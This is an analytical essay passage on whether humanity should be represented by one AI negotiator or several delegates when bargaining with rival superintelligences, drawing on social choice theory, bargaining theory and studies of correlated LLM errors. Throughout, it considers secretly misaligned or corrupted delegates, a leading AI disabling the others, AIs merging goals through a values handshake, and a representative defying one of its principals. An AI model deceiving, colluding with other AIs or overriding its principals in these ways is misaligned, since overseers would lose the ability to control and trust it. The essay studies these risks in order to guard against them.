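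A robot with fixed weights can't make this bet for them. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving Alice the cake scores 30r, cutting it in half scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The colour doesn't affect these scores, so the robot always cuts the cake in half if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and gives it all to Bob if r is lower. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but either Alice or Bob would still expect no more than 20.

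Critch proves that a plan is efficient only if, at every step, the machine chooses the action that maximises

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ is the first principal's starting weight. P₁ is the probability, under this principal's original beliefs, of everything the machine has observed so far, given what the machine did. E₁ is how much the principal would expect to gain from the action. The second principal's terms work the same way, and the result extends to any number of principals. If they all share the same beliefs, the P terms are equal and make no difference, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

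Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red. Alice gave this a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their weights are now in the ratio 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9 to 1. Alice has 90% of the total weight, which is above 2/3, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

If Alice won a second bet like this, the ratio would be 81 to 1. Small disagreements add up too. Suppose Alice gives each of 1,000 unrelated events a 60% chance, Bob gives each a 50% chance, and 600 of them happen. Alice's weight would then be over 500 million times Bob's. A principal that learned from its mistakes would lose less weight, but a representative that served humanity for centuries could end up giving almost all the weight to whoever had made the best forecasts at the start.

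Bob was happy with the arrangement before the robot saw the cake. Now he gets nothing, and would gain 20 by forcing a return to equal shares. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, accept that such a contract works only if the principals are still willing to uphold it once they know who has won. A government that lost a bet like this might still have an army, so the representative would have to be able to defy one of its own principals to enforce the contract. And if everyone expects the loser to break the contract, nobody has much reason to make the bet.

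A smaller bet would help. Suppose the robot can also cut the cake into quarters, with one quarter worth 10 and three quarters worth 25. If the winner gets three quarters and the loser gets one, each expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. That is worse than 27 but better than 20, and the loser would stay if walking out would bring less than 10.

Even so, these bets make the representative give less weight to people whose government made a bad forecast. A country could lose most of its weight because its leaders misjudged a rival, and its children would lose as much as its leaders did. People might reasonably forbid such bets in the representative's instructions even if every government wanted them.

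Critch's result doesn't determine the starting weights either, since a plan that ignores Bob completely can be efficient. Critch notes that each principal would also want at least as much as it could get without the agreement, which gives it a reason to exaggerate that amount.

The bets would be unnecessary if the principals trusted the representative's forecasts more than their own, because they would then share its beliefs and disagree only about values.

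### Three possible instructions

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that an AI act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wanted to help Fred would take into account that he would have asked for box B if he had known. Yudkowsky wants the AI to do this for all of humanity, and to act only where people's improved wishes agree.

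The AI would weigh preferences by their strength and clarity as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's improved wishes diverged, it would leave options open. If those wishes were too chaotic to work out, it would refer the problem to its programmers or shut itself down safely.

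Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives the example of a humanity that agrees it doesn't want to be turned into paperclips but can't agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and let them choose their own toppings. The account also suggests that people with different values could accept the procedure before anyone knew the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree to let an experiment decide.

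Leaving options open is harder in a negotiation, because a rival may insist on dividing up space now, as in the 2026 scenario. Shutting down halfway through the talks would be even worse. People also couldn't easily check whether the representative had understood their improved wishes. Yudkowsky warns against believing a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants when Fred objects. He thinks an AI calls for different precautions, but people who hated a treaty their representative signed would be in much the same position as Fred.

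People's improved wishes might also agree on something terrible. Arbital considers a world where 90% of people would, even after reflection, be happy to own artificial people as slaves. It suggests that the AI act on the result only if the people who contributed to the AI would approve, judging by their own improved wishes. If they wouldn't, the AI would try again, leaving out any part of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power. If the contributors would reject the second result too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it would give the AI's makers a veto over everyone else.

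Another option is a moral parliament, which Bostrom suggested as a way to act when unsure which moral theory is right. The representative would simulate delegates for humanity's different outlooks and let them bargain over what it should ask for. Delegates whose values didn't converge could trade. Those who cared intensely about animals, for example, could give way on other matters in return for a ban on cruelty. A rival couldn't offer the delegates separate deals unless it interfered with the representative's workings.

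The trades depend on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate then has a chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg found a serious flaw in this. Suppose 1% of the delegates sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future would be good. Without an agreement, the other 99% face a 99% chance of a good future, worth 1, and a 1% chance of hell, worth −100, which averages −0.01. They would be better off with an empty future worth 0, so the 1% can demand all of humanity's resources in return for not creating hell. According to Arbital, this is reason enough not to give each delegate a chance of dictatorship when talks fail. If humanity instead kept what it already had, the 1% would have no such threat, but any delegate who liked things as they were could hold out.

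In a discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, its author argues that people can't leave it to a clever AI to choose how to turn billions of people's wishes into one set of goals. There are many ways to do this, and the AI would already need some goals to judge which was best.

A minimal mandate would cover only what nearly everyone wants, such as survival and the freedom to decide everything else later. Where people's values don't converge, the representative would leave the matter to future humans. This resembles the first stage of Yudkowsky's later plan, in which people start with an AI that does a limited task and postpone the larger questions.

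However, the mandate can't be too minimal. A representative that cared only about survival would give up all of space to raise humanity's chance of surviving from 99.9% to 99.91%. The representative also needs to know how much risk to accept in return for more resources. People would disagree about this, but mostly along a single line from cautious to bold.

That makes the problem much easier. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority preferences can't cycle if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The median person's favourite then beats every alternative in a majority vote. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem, which applies to methods that must work for every possible set of rankings. People could therefore vote on how much risk to accept for a given share of space without first agreeing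 on what to do with the space.

The minimal mandate looks the most usable of the three in a negotiation, as long as the offers stay on that line. But a rival could bring up other matters, such as whether humans may create artificial people. Once people have to weigh two or more matters against each other, cycles can return. Some people would also object to humans getting any more of space.

### Would separate delegates avoid the problem?

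Separate delegates would avoid some of this problem, because countries could use their own shares of the resources according to their own values, without agreeing on a common scale. But each national delegate would still need a ranking drawn from millions of people who disagree. Some questions also can't be settled country by country. If one country thinks it monstrous to create artificial minds that suffer and another plans to create billions of them, their delegates have to bargain over it.

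If the delegates share the same beliefs and reach an efficient agreement, the outcome maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. Nobody would have chosen those weights, and they would probably reflect power.

Suppose humanity can get 42 units from a settlement with a rival if two countries cooperate. Alone, the strong country could get 30 and the weak country 2. The Nash bargaining solution splits the remaining 10 equally, so the strong country gets 35 and the weak one gets 7. If four-fifths of the people live in the weak country, equal shares per person would instead give it 33.6.

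A single representative doesn't remove this difference in power. The strong country wouldn't join an arrangement that gave it 8.4 if it could get 30 on its own. One reader of Arbital's page objects on similar grounds to giving everyone equal weight, arguing that if the aim is to avoid a conflict over AI, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break away. In this example, the strong country has to get at least 30, so the weak one can get at most 12.

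The two countries might agree to fairer weights if they set them early, before either knew which would be the strong one. That is easier with a single representative, because its principals have to discuss the weights before it starts work. But whichever country turned out to be strong would then have to share the proceeds of the power it had won, which is the opposite of Bob's position with the cake.

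Giving every delegate a veto would protect the weak country, but it would also let any one delegate block the rest. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied groups whose strict preferences must be consistent but whose ties needn't be, with Arrow's other conditions still in place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a group must contain a set of people who get their way when they all agree, and any one of them can stop the group from preferring an option that they strictly oppose. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto oligarchy", after the rule that let any single deputy end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and cancel everything it had passed. In the eighteenth century, foreign powers paid deputies to use this veto against reforms. By 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves.

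## Which arrangement better survives a representative that fails?

Good instructions don't help if the representative doesn't follow them. It could be secretly misaligned, a rival could corrupt it or the people who direct it, or it could make a terrible but honest mistake. Nobody knows the real chance that a representative would fail in one of these ways, but suppose it is 10% for each representative, to keep the arithmetic simple.

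A single representative would then fail 10% of the time, and when it did, humanity could lose everything it was negotiating for. With five delegates, the result depends mostly on how much damage a failed delegate can do to the others.

### Five delegates under different rules

Suppose five delegates each hold a fifth of humanity's resources, can lose only that fifth, and fail independently with a probability of 10%. Humanity still loses 10% of its resources on average, but the chance of losing everything is only 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. There is a 59% chance that no delegate fails and a 33% chance that exactly one does.

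People who are indifferent to risk would see no advantage in this. But suppose four times the resources are worth only twice as much to you. A single representative is then as good as a guaranteed 81% of the resources, and five delegates are as good as a guaranteed 89%. If you mainly want some humans to survive somewhere, five delegates are far better.

However, one delegate's failure may damage more than its own share. A misaligned delegate could attack the others, or sign a deal that helps a rival build weapons. If any one of the five can bind or ruin the rest, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, about four times the 10% risk with a single representative.

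Voting changes the result again. If a deal needs three signatures out of five, at least three delegates have to fail before they can pass a bad one:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

This pessimistically assumes that failed delegates would all sign the same bad deal. They could also refuse to sign a good one:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that failed delegates can pass a bad deal | Chance that failed delegates can block a good deal |
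|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Giving every delegate a veto stops nearly all bad deals, but it leaves a 41% chance that a failed delegate could block a good one. If the alternative to a deal is war, blocking a good deal could be as bad as signing a bad one.

The number of delegates matters less than the voting rule. Suppose each delegate has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others. Under majority voting, going from three delegates to five cuts the chance of a bad deal from 2.8% to 0.9%. If any one of the five can bind the others, the chance rises to 41%. If instead all five always fail together, the chance is 10% under every rule, so the other four add no protection.

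### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Delegates built by different nations probably wouldn't fail independently, because their makers would share methods and train them on much of the same text. Several researchers have measured how often language models fail together on test questions, but nobody can yet measure this for superintelligent negotiators.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after accounting for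 shared companies and designs, which suggests that very capable AIs may also make similar mistakes.

Independent delegates would also have to fail on different questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from American, Chinese and French developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second sentence related to the first. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

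9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli counts the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share.

Mathematics leaves less room for interpretation. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition problems, and every model failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). That is about 2.5 times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

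Chen also proves that pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole group will fail. Suppose three delegates each fail 10% of the time, and any two fail together 1% of the time, as independent delegates would. All three might never fail together, or they might do so 1% of the time, ten times as often as if they were fully independent. Testing delegates in pairs could therefore miss the most important danger, that all of them fail at once.

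Forecasting is closer to a negotiator's work, because a negotiator has to guess whether a rival will carry out a threat. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. Still, three delegates would protect humanity no better than one if they all believed the same bluff.

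To see what this does to the five delegates, take Kohli's 0.39 and suppose that 39% of the time they all share the same fate, and the rest of the time they fail independently:

| Rule | Independent | Correlation of 0.39 | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can bind the rest | 41% | 29% | 10% |
| Three must sign | 0.9% | 4.4% | 10% |
| All five must sign | 0.001% | 3.9% | 10% |

All five delegates now fail together about once in 26 times instead of once in 100,000. Majority voting still more than halves the risk compared with a single representative, but without correlation it reduced the risk by a factor of more than ten. If any delegate can bind the others, correlation helps, because the failures happen together instead of at different times. Other patterns with the same pairwise correlation would give different numbers.

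### Would different makers help?

Nations could choose delegates from unrelated model families. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. They used 15 models from five families and read each model's judgement of true and false claims from its internal activity. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for mixed pairs. But both models in a mixed pair accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, only slightly less than the 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another method of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

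The formula they use explains why the benefit is so small. If two delegates each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation r, both fail with probability

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If each delegate has a 10% chance of failing, lowering the correlation between two delegates' failures from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both fail from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving each delegate's chance of failing to 5% reduces it to 2.0%. Making each delegate more reliable may therefore help more than choosing delegates from different makers.

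A majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is an argument for a single representative if people can tell in advance which AI is best.

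These measurements are a better guide to honest mistakes than to betrayal. AIs that became misaligned for the same reason might still want different things, so they wouldn't automatically support the same bad treaty. A rival could try to win over each AI by offering something that AI wanted, but this would be harder than deceiving them all with one lie. Corruption depends more on the people who direct each delegate, and someone could buy votes on several committees at once.

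A nation that wanted an independent delegate would have to train it on different data with different methods. If one alignment method is clearly the safest, some delegates would have to be trained with a less safe one. Similar delegates may also find it easier to reach the same decision without communicating, which has advantages.

### Can misaligned AIs keep each other honest?

So far, we have assumed that each representative either works or fails. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a user who consults several AIs, each misaligned in a different way. In one example, drug companies sponsor a doctor's AI advisers. Each AI's goals are to get the patient the best treatment and to get the doctor to prescribe its sponsor's drug.

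Suppose drug A is worth 5 to the patient and drug B is worth 7, and each AI adds 4 to the score of its sponsor's drug:

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 5 | 7 |
| Score from company A's AI | 9 | 7 |
| Score from company B's AI | 5 | 11 |
| Average of the two AIs | 7 | 9 |

The average is 2 points too high for both drugs, so the biases cancel out in the comparison and B still comes out ahead by the right amount. This is an example of the convex-hull assumption that some weighted mix of the AIs' goals, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own goal. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

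The main proof starts from an equilibrium, where none of the AIs can do better by changing only its own advice. Each could switch to the advice a perfectly aligned AI would give, and the doctor would follow it. Since none can gain by switching, each must already be doing at least as well as it would if the doctor had that advice. The same is then true for the weighted mix of their goals. That mix matches the doctor's own goal, so the doctor must be doing at least as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. If the doctor were prescribing drug A, for example, company B's AI could raise its score from 5 to 11 by explaining why drug B was better, so the AIs would not be in equilibrium.

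If the mix matches the user's goal to within ε, the user loses at most 2ε. The argument also requires that perfect advice lead the user to the same choice whichever AI gives it. Collina and colleagues show that this holds if an aligned AI could teach the user the best action, or if the user tests all the AIs and then relies only on the best one. They prove a similar but weaker guarantee for a user who reports beliefs honestly and sometimes chooses a slightly worse option.

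They also tried to find suitable mixes in practice, using 100 differently prompted versions of a language model. The best mix had about half the error of the best single version on ethical judgements, and about a quarter of its error on film ratings. An equally weighted average did worse than the best single version on film ratings, so the choice of weights matters.

The assumption is plausible for rival drug companies, because each company's gain is another's loss. It is harder to justify for AIs whose makers all tried to align them and failed. Collina and colleagues show that the goals of many such AIs would average out to the user's goal if their errors were independent and not biased in any direction. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, their formula requires 415 AIs to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, though fewer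 might be enough. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that all the AIs share. If every AI ignored the same side effect, any mix of their goals would ignore it too.

The result may not carry over to bargaining with rivals. In the result's setting, the doctor makes the final choice and the AIs can only try to influence it, but a rival that can take what it wants doesn't need anyone's trust. Rivals' goals may also contain nothing that humans value, in which case no combination of those goals would add up to human welfare, however many rivals there are.

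An equilibrium only rules out changes by one AI at a time, so rivals could still act together. If the two drug companies' AIs merged their goals with equal weights, the merged AI would still prefer the right drug. But if company A's AI had more than three-quarters of the weight, the merged AI would prefer drug A. In a values handshake, the weights reflect each party's strength, and there is no reason those weights would serve humans.

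Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a user who interprets advice perfectly and AIs that commit to their behaviour in advance, and that the equilibrium may be extremely hard to find. Real audiences are easier to fool than this user. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found that training language models to compete for sales, votes and social media engagement made them less aligned, even when their instructions told them to stay truthful.

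The theory is more relevant to advice about a deal than to negotiating one. Before humanity accepts a draft treaty, people could ask several AIs with different biases to criticise it. A sequel, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), suggests that each nation should have advisers adapted to it. When providers can tailor their AIs to each user, a version of the guarantee holds for users with different values. When everyone gets the same model, a provider may withhold information from all users to stop some of them from acting on it, so there can be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful. Such tailored advisers could also help people supervise a single representative.

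### When most AIs are misaligned

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each new AI has only a 10% chance of being aligned, and tentatively conclude that many AIs would be safer than one that had defeated all the others. The aligned minority could speak for humans and join coalitions, as small states do in international politics.

Having many AIs makes it more likely that humans have some advocates, but it doesn't raise the average share of power that aligned AIs hold, which is 10% either way. Having many helps if a few advocates are enough to secure human survival, but not if the majority decides everything. If five AIs have equal votes, the chance that at least three are aligned is only 0.9%, compared with a 10% chance that a single AI is aligned.

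This is the earlier calculation in reverse. Majority voting makes the more likely outcome more likely still, so it protects humans when most AIs are aligned and hurts them when most aren't. With odds this bad, humans would do better if each AI had its own share or a veto, since there is a 41% chance at least one of the five is aligned. Whether separate delegates should vote therefore depends on how good people have become at aligning AIs.

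Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that in a world with many AIs, long wars between the AIs could kill human bystanders. They concede that if such wars are likely enough, taking a one-time risk on a single AI might be safer.

A group of several AIs might also soon be reduced to one. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the leading AI can disable the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time it needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the second AI is 60 days behind, the leader wins easily. If an attack takes 30 days and the second AI is only 15 days behind, the second AI can defend itself in time. If AI delegates represent humanity, a majority vote therefore offers little protection against a misaligned delegate that is far ahead of the rest, because it might disable the others before they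 can outvote it.

### Checking one system or several

All of these comparisons use the same failure rate for a single representative and for each of the five delegates. The single representative might well be more reliable, because every safety researcher and inspector could work on one system instead of dividing their time among five.

If five delegates decide by majority and each fails independently 10% of the time, a single representative is safer only if checking can cut its failure rate from 10% to below 0.9%. If the delegates' failures have a correlation of 0.39, checking only has to cut that rate to below 4.4%. That means preventing slightly more than half of the failures, which seems possible for ordinary mistakes. It might be impossible for deliberate deception if nobody knows how to detect it, however many people are checking.

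Inspecting five delegates wouldn't necessarily take five times as much work as inspecting one. If they share a design, inspectors who find a flaw in one can fix it in all of them. But the delegates would also share any flaw that the inspectors missed, so having several of them adds the least protection when checking them takes the least work.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers a similar choice between one project to build advanced AI and several. A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. But its value might provoke stronger and earlier attacks, and a big enough project could have more people and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought also thinks a secret loyalty would probably be easier to hide in a single project's AI, because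 fewer outside experts could expose it. It tentatively concludes that a single project would be worse, mainly because it would concentrate power.

The same trade-off applies to a single representative. With five delegates, how much protection the extra delegates provide again depends on the decision rule. A rival would have to subvert three if the majority decides, but only the weakest one if any delegate can bind the rest.

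Several delegates can also expose each other's failures by disagreeing. If two delegates each fail 10% of the time, independently, the second works in 90% of the cases where the first fails. If their failures have a correlation of 0.36, that drops to 58%. People would then have to work out which delegate was right, which the human experts in the 2026 scenario failed to do.

Agreement is harder to check. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking two AIs about both a claim and its opposite. If both AIs accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they must have made the same mistake, and inspectors can spot it without knowing the right answer. But this test catches only AIs that contradict themselves. An AI that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one passes, and a superintelligence that was hiding something would presumably avoid contradicting itself.

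## Can separate delegates act together when it matters?

Humanity's delegates could still bargain with rivals as a group, even if they answer to different principals. They could promise each other not to make separate deals, merge before they meet a rival, or share one negotiator and keep the right to approve its deals. If they think alike, they might even cooperate without an agreement.

### A pact against separate deals

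On 1 January 1942, 26 governments at war with the Axis powers signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each promised to use its full resources against the enemies it was fighting and not to make a separate armistice or peace with them. According to *United Nations*, an official American account, the United States proposed the pledge shortly after it entered the war.

None of the signatories made a separate peace with Germany, but they didn't rely on the pledge alone. In 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill announced that they would accept only unconditional surrender, partly to reassure Stalin that they wouldn't settle with Hitler. Stalin still accused them of bad faith in 1945, when American intelligence officers met a German general in Switzerland with no Soviet representative present.

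Two earlier pledges failed. Britain, France and Russia made one in 1914, but a new Russian government signed a separate peace with Germany in March 1918. Britain and France made another in March 1940, but France signed an armistice three months later, after German troops had taken Paris. Russia and France each broke their pledge when they could no longer keep fighting.

A pact among AI delegates could include a penalty for signing the rival's offer. In the 10-6-1 example, the rival pays about 17 for three signatures that are worth 21 to it. If each delegate first puts up a bond of 2, which it forfeits if it signs, the rival has to add 2 to each offer. The three signatures then cost it about 23, so it gives up.

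The delegates need a larger bond if they panic and each expects the other two to sign. A delegate would then get only 1 by refusing, so with a bond of 2 the rival can buy its signature for about 3. Each signature is worth 7 to the rival, so the bond has to be just over 6 to make the price too high. But if forfeited bonds go to whoever stays loyal, a bond of just over 2 is enough, because a delegate that expects the other two to sign can also expect to collect both of their bonds by refusing.

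It also matters who holds the bonds. The economist Thomas Schelling points out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that if you promise to pay a third party a penalty for giving way, your opponent can buy your release from that third party. A rival could do this if a bank held A's bond. If B and C held the bond instead, they would be harder to persuade, because A's signature would hurt them.

None of this works unless the delegates can detect a separate deal, and a rival would presumably help to hide one. They also have to agree on what counts as a separate deal. If the pact bans all trade with rivals, it could prevent people from getting a cure for cancer. If it bans only military cooperation, a rival could pay for computing power and claim it is for medical research.

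Nobody wants to be the first to give up the option of a separate deal. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a solution modelled on nuclear disarmament, in which the parties take turns giving up options and each checks the other's last step before taking its own. AIs could do this by adding lines of code that rule out certain actions. But there isn't always a sequence that gives nobody a reason to stop halfway, and it can be extremely hard to work out whether one exists.

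Delegates that expected to deal with each other for a long time might keep the pact without bonds, to protect their reputations, but this arrangement could be fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe simulations of a social network in which, as conditions gradually changed, the group able to sustain cooperation suddenly went from everyone to nobody.

A pact effectively gives every delegate the kind of veto that looked best in Segal's model. It also carries the usual risk that one failed delegate blocks a deal the others need.

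### Merging before they meet a rival

Delegates in a pact still have their own interests, so each has a reason to cheat. They could remove that reason with a values handshake among themselves, after which rivals would face one AI pursuing a weighted mix of human goals. The delegates would first have to verify each other's goals, and their principals would have to agree on how much weight each goal gets. That agreement is easiest to reach before anyone knows who will be strong.

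A rival that heard about a planned merger could offer the weaker delegate more to stay out. In the earlier example, the strong and weak countries' delegates get 35 and 7 of 100 units if they merge, and 30 and 2 if they don't. If the rival offers the weak delegate 8 to stay out and it accepts, the weak delegate gains 1 and the strong one loses 5 compared with merging, while the rival keeps 62 units instead of 58. The strong delegate could raise the weak one's share to almost 12 and still be better off than alone, but the rival could also go that high. At best, the strong delegate has to give the weak one a much larger share to secure the merger.

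The delegates therefore have a reason to merge early and in secret. But secrecy would make it hard to get real consent from the people whose goals they were combining.

A merger would also be hard to undo, because a government can't remove its values from a successor AI the way it can leave an alliance. And if any of the delegates were secretly misaligned, the successor would give some weight to that delegate's goals, so each delegate that joined would add to the risk.

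A more limited merger would cover only negotiations with rivals, much as EU countries share a trade negotiator but keep their own armies. Each principal would still have its own AI to advise it on whether to accept the result.

### One negotiator, many approvals

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Robert Putnam (1988) calls this kind of negotiation a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative agreement. At the second, each side's constituents accept or reject it as it stands, since any amendment would reopen the talks. A side's "win-set" is the set of agreements its constituents would approve.

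A small win-set makes agreement less likely, because the two sides' win-sets have to overlap. But it can get a side better terms, because its negotiator can honestly say that a worse deal would fail at home. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and 68 eventually did.

In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, both sides prefer peace if humans get between 32 and 52, and the Nash solution gives them 42. Now suppose the negotiator needs approval from five blocs of countries, whose minimums for humanity's share are 34, 37, 40, 46 and 55 units.

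| Approvals needed | Smallest human share that passes | What humans get |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40 | 42 |
| 4 of 5 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 of 5 | 55 | 32, from a war |

Requiring three approvals makes no difference, because an offer of 42 would pass anyway. If the negotiator needs four, the rival has to concede another 4 units, which it does because keeping 54 is still better than the 48 it expects from war. If the negotiator needs all five, the rival would keep only 45, so it fights.

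In practice, nobody would know the blocs' limits this precisely. Humans gain 4 units from moving from three approvals to four if it works, but lose 10 if it leads to war. The move therefore benefits them on average only if it adds less than a 29% chance of war, and people who thought a war might kill everyone would accept far less risk.

Schelling explains why limiting your own options can help you bargain, with the example of a man who wants a house worth $20,000 to him. The man makes a binding $5,000 bet that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he won't do it. A seller who knows this has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer could get the same result by sending an agent with a fixed limit, if the only people who could change it weren't due to meet for months.

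Human slowness could help in bargaining, though most arguments about superintelligence treat it as a weakness. If a ratification vote takes six weeks and the AI negotiator can prove that it can't sign without one, the rival gains little by pressing the negotiator for a quick concession. But the rival could appeal directly to the voters, or commit itself to a demand first. Schelling warns that two parties who each commit themselves before hearing from the other can end up with incompatible demands that neither can withdraw.

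The rival may also doubt that the negotiator can deliver. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a negotiator can't get a promise approved, as distinct from choosing to break it. In the 1960s, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a system for valuing certain imports, but Congress refused to approve the change. An AI couldn't solve this problem by proving its own honesty, because the doubt would be about the humans it represents.

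The approval requirement is useful only if those humans might say no. Putnam notes that a win-set grows when constituents have more to lose from no agreement. People terrified of war might approve almost anything, and a rival would know that.

Divisions among the delegates could also give the rival more choice. In Putnam's example, 45% of voters would accept only deal A, 45% would accept only deal B, and 10% would accept either. Either deal would pass with 55% of the vote, so the other side can push for the one it prefers. If 90% accepted only A, the other side could get only A.

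*Group bargaining* (Sethi and Yoo, 2024) examines how a group's rules affect its share when two groups divide a fixed surplus. A group that needs a larger majority to approve a deal gets a larger total share, and its members divide that share more equally. The group's size doesn't affect its total share, so by analogy, 195 countries would get no more in total than ten would under the same approval rule.

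The Marriner S. Eccles Institute's *Rules for effective intergroup bargaining* uses a treaty between the United States and Canada to explain the effect of requiring a larger majority. If a simple majority of senators could approve the treaty, Canada could propose one that was good for only 26 of the 50 states. Because approval takes two-thirds, the treaty has to be good for 34, which makes it harder for Canada to play states off against each other.

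Sethi and Yoo also find that a group gets less if only some of its members can shape the proposals. The other members know they will never write a deal that suits them, so they settle for less. If the United States and China drafted humanity's proposals and everyone else only voted on them, humanity could get a smaller total share and divide it less equally.

The Institute's historical example is the 1944 water treaty with Mexico. The United States got more water from the Rio Grande, which only Texas could use, and gave up water from the Colorado River, which mostly supplied farmers in California. A senator from Texas chaired the committee that handled the treaty. The treaty needed the votes of 64 of the 96 senators, which limited how far Mexico could exploit the two states' competing interests, but California still lost water.

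In Sethi and Yoo's model, tough rules can't destroy the surplus the groups are dividing, but they could in a negotiation with a rival superintelligence. Requiring a large majority therefore seems better than requiring unanimity.

The political scientist Macartan Humphreys finds that negotiators benefit from unity at home on issues where the two sides agree, and from dissent at home on issues where they don't. If every human bloc wants peace but some hold out for better terms, the negotiator can credibly ask for more. But a rival could also look for allies among the blocs. Before the 1978 Bonn economic summit, some American negotiators invited foreign governments to put more pressure on the United States, because they privately favoured the policy those governments were demanding.

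### Would similar delegates cooperate anyway?

Delegates whose principals want nearly the same thing can still fail to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two AIs that provide a service together. Suppose the service is a shared defence system. Each AI chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part, and the quality of the whole system equals that of the worse part. Each AI's score is the quality of the whole system, plus a bonus of 4 if its own part is worse or 2 if the parts are equal. The bonus might represent money its principal saves.

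If both AIs choose 7, each scores 9. But if one chooses 6 instead, it scores 10 and the other scores 6. The same incentive to undercut applies at every lower number until both choose 0 and score 2, which is the only stable outcome. This could happen even if each AI were perfectly aligned with its own part of humanity.

Superrationality might prevent this. The classic illustration is the twin prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two delegates are exact copies and can't communicate, and a rival offers each of them a separate deal:

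| | B refuses | B signs |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 2 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A signs** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by signing. The same is true for B, so ordinary game theory predicts that both will sign and get 1 each. But two copies with the same information will make the same decision, so either both will refuse or both will sign. If A takes its own choice as evidence of B's, it should refuse.

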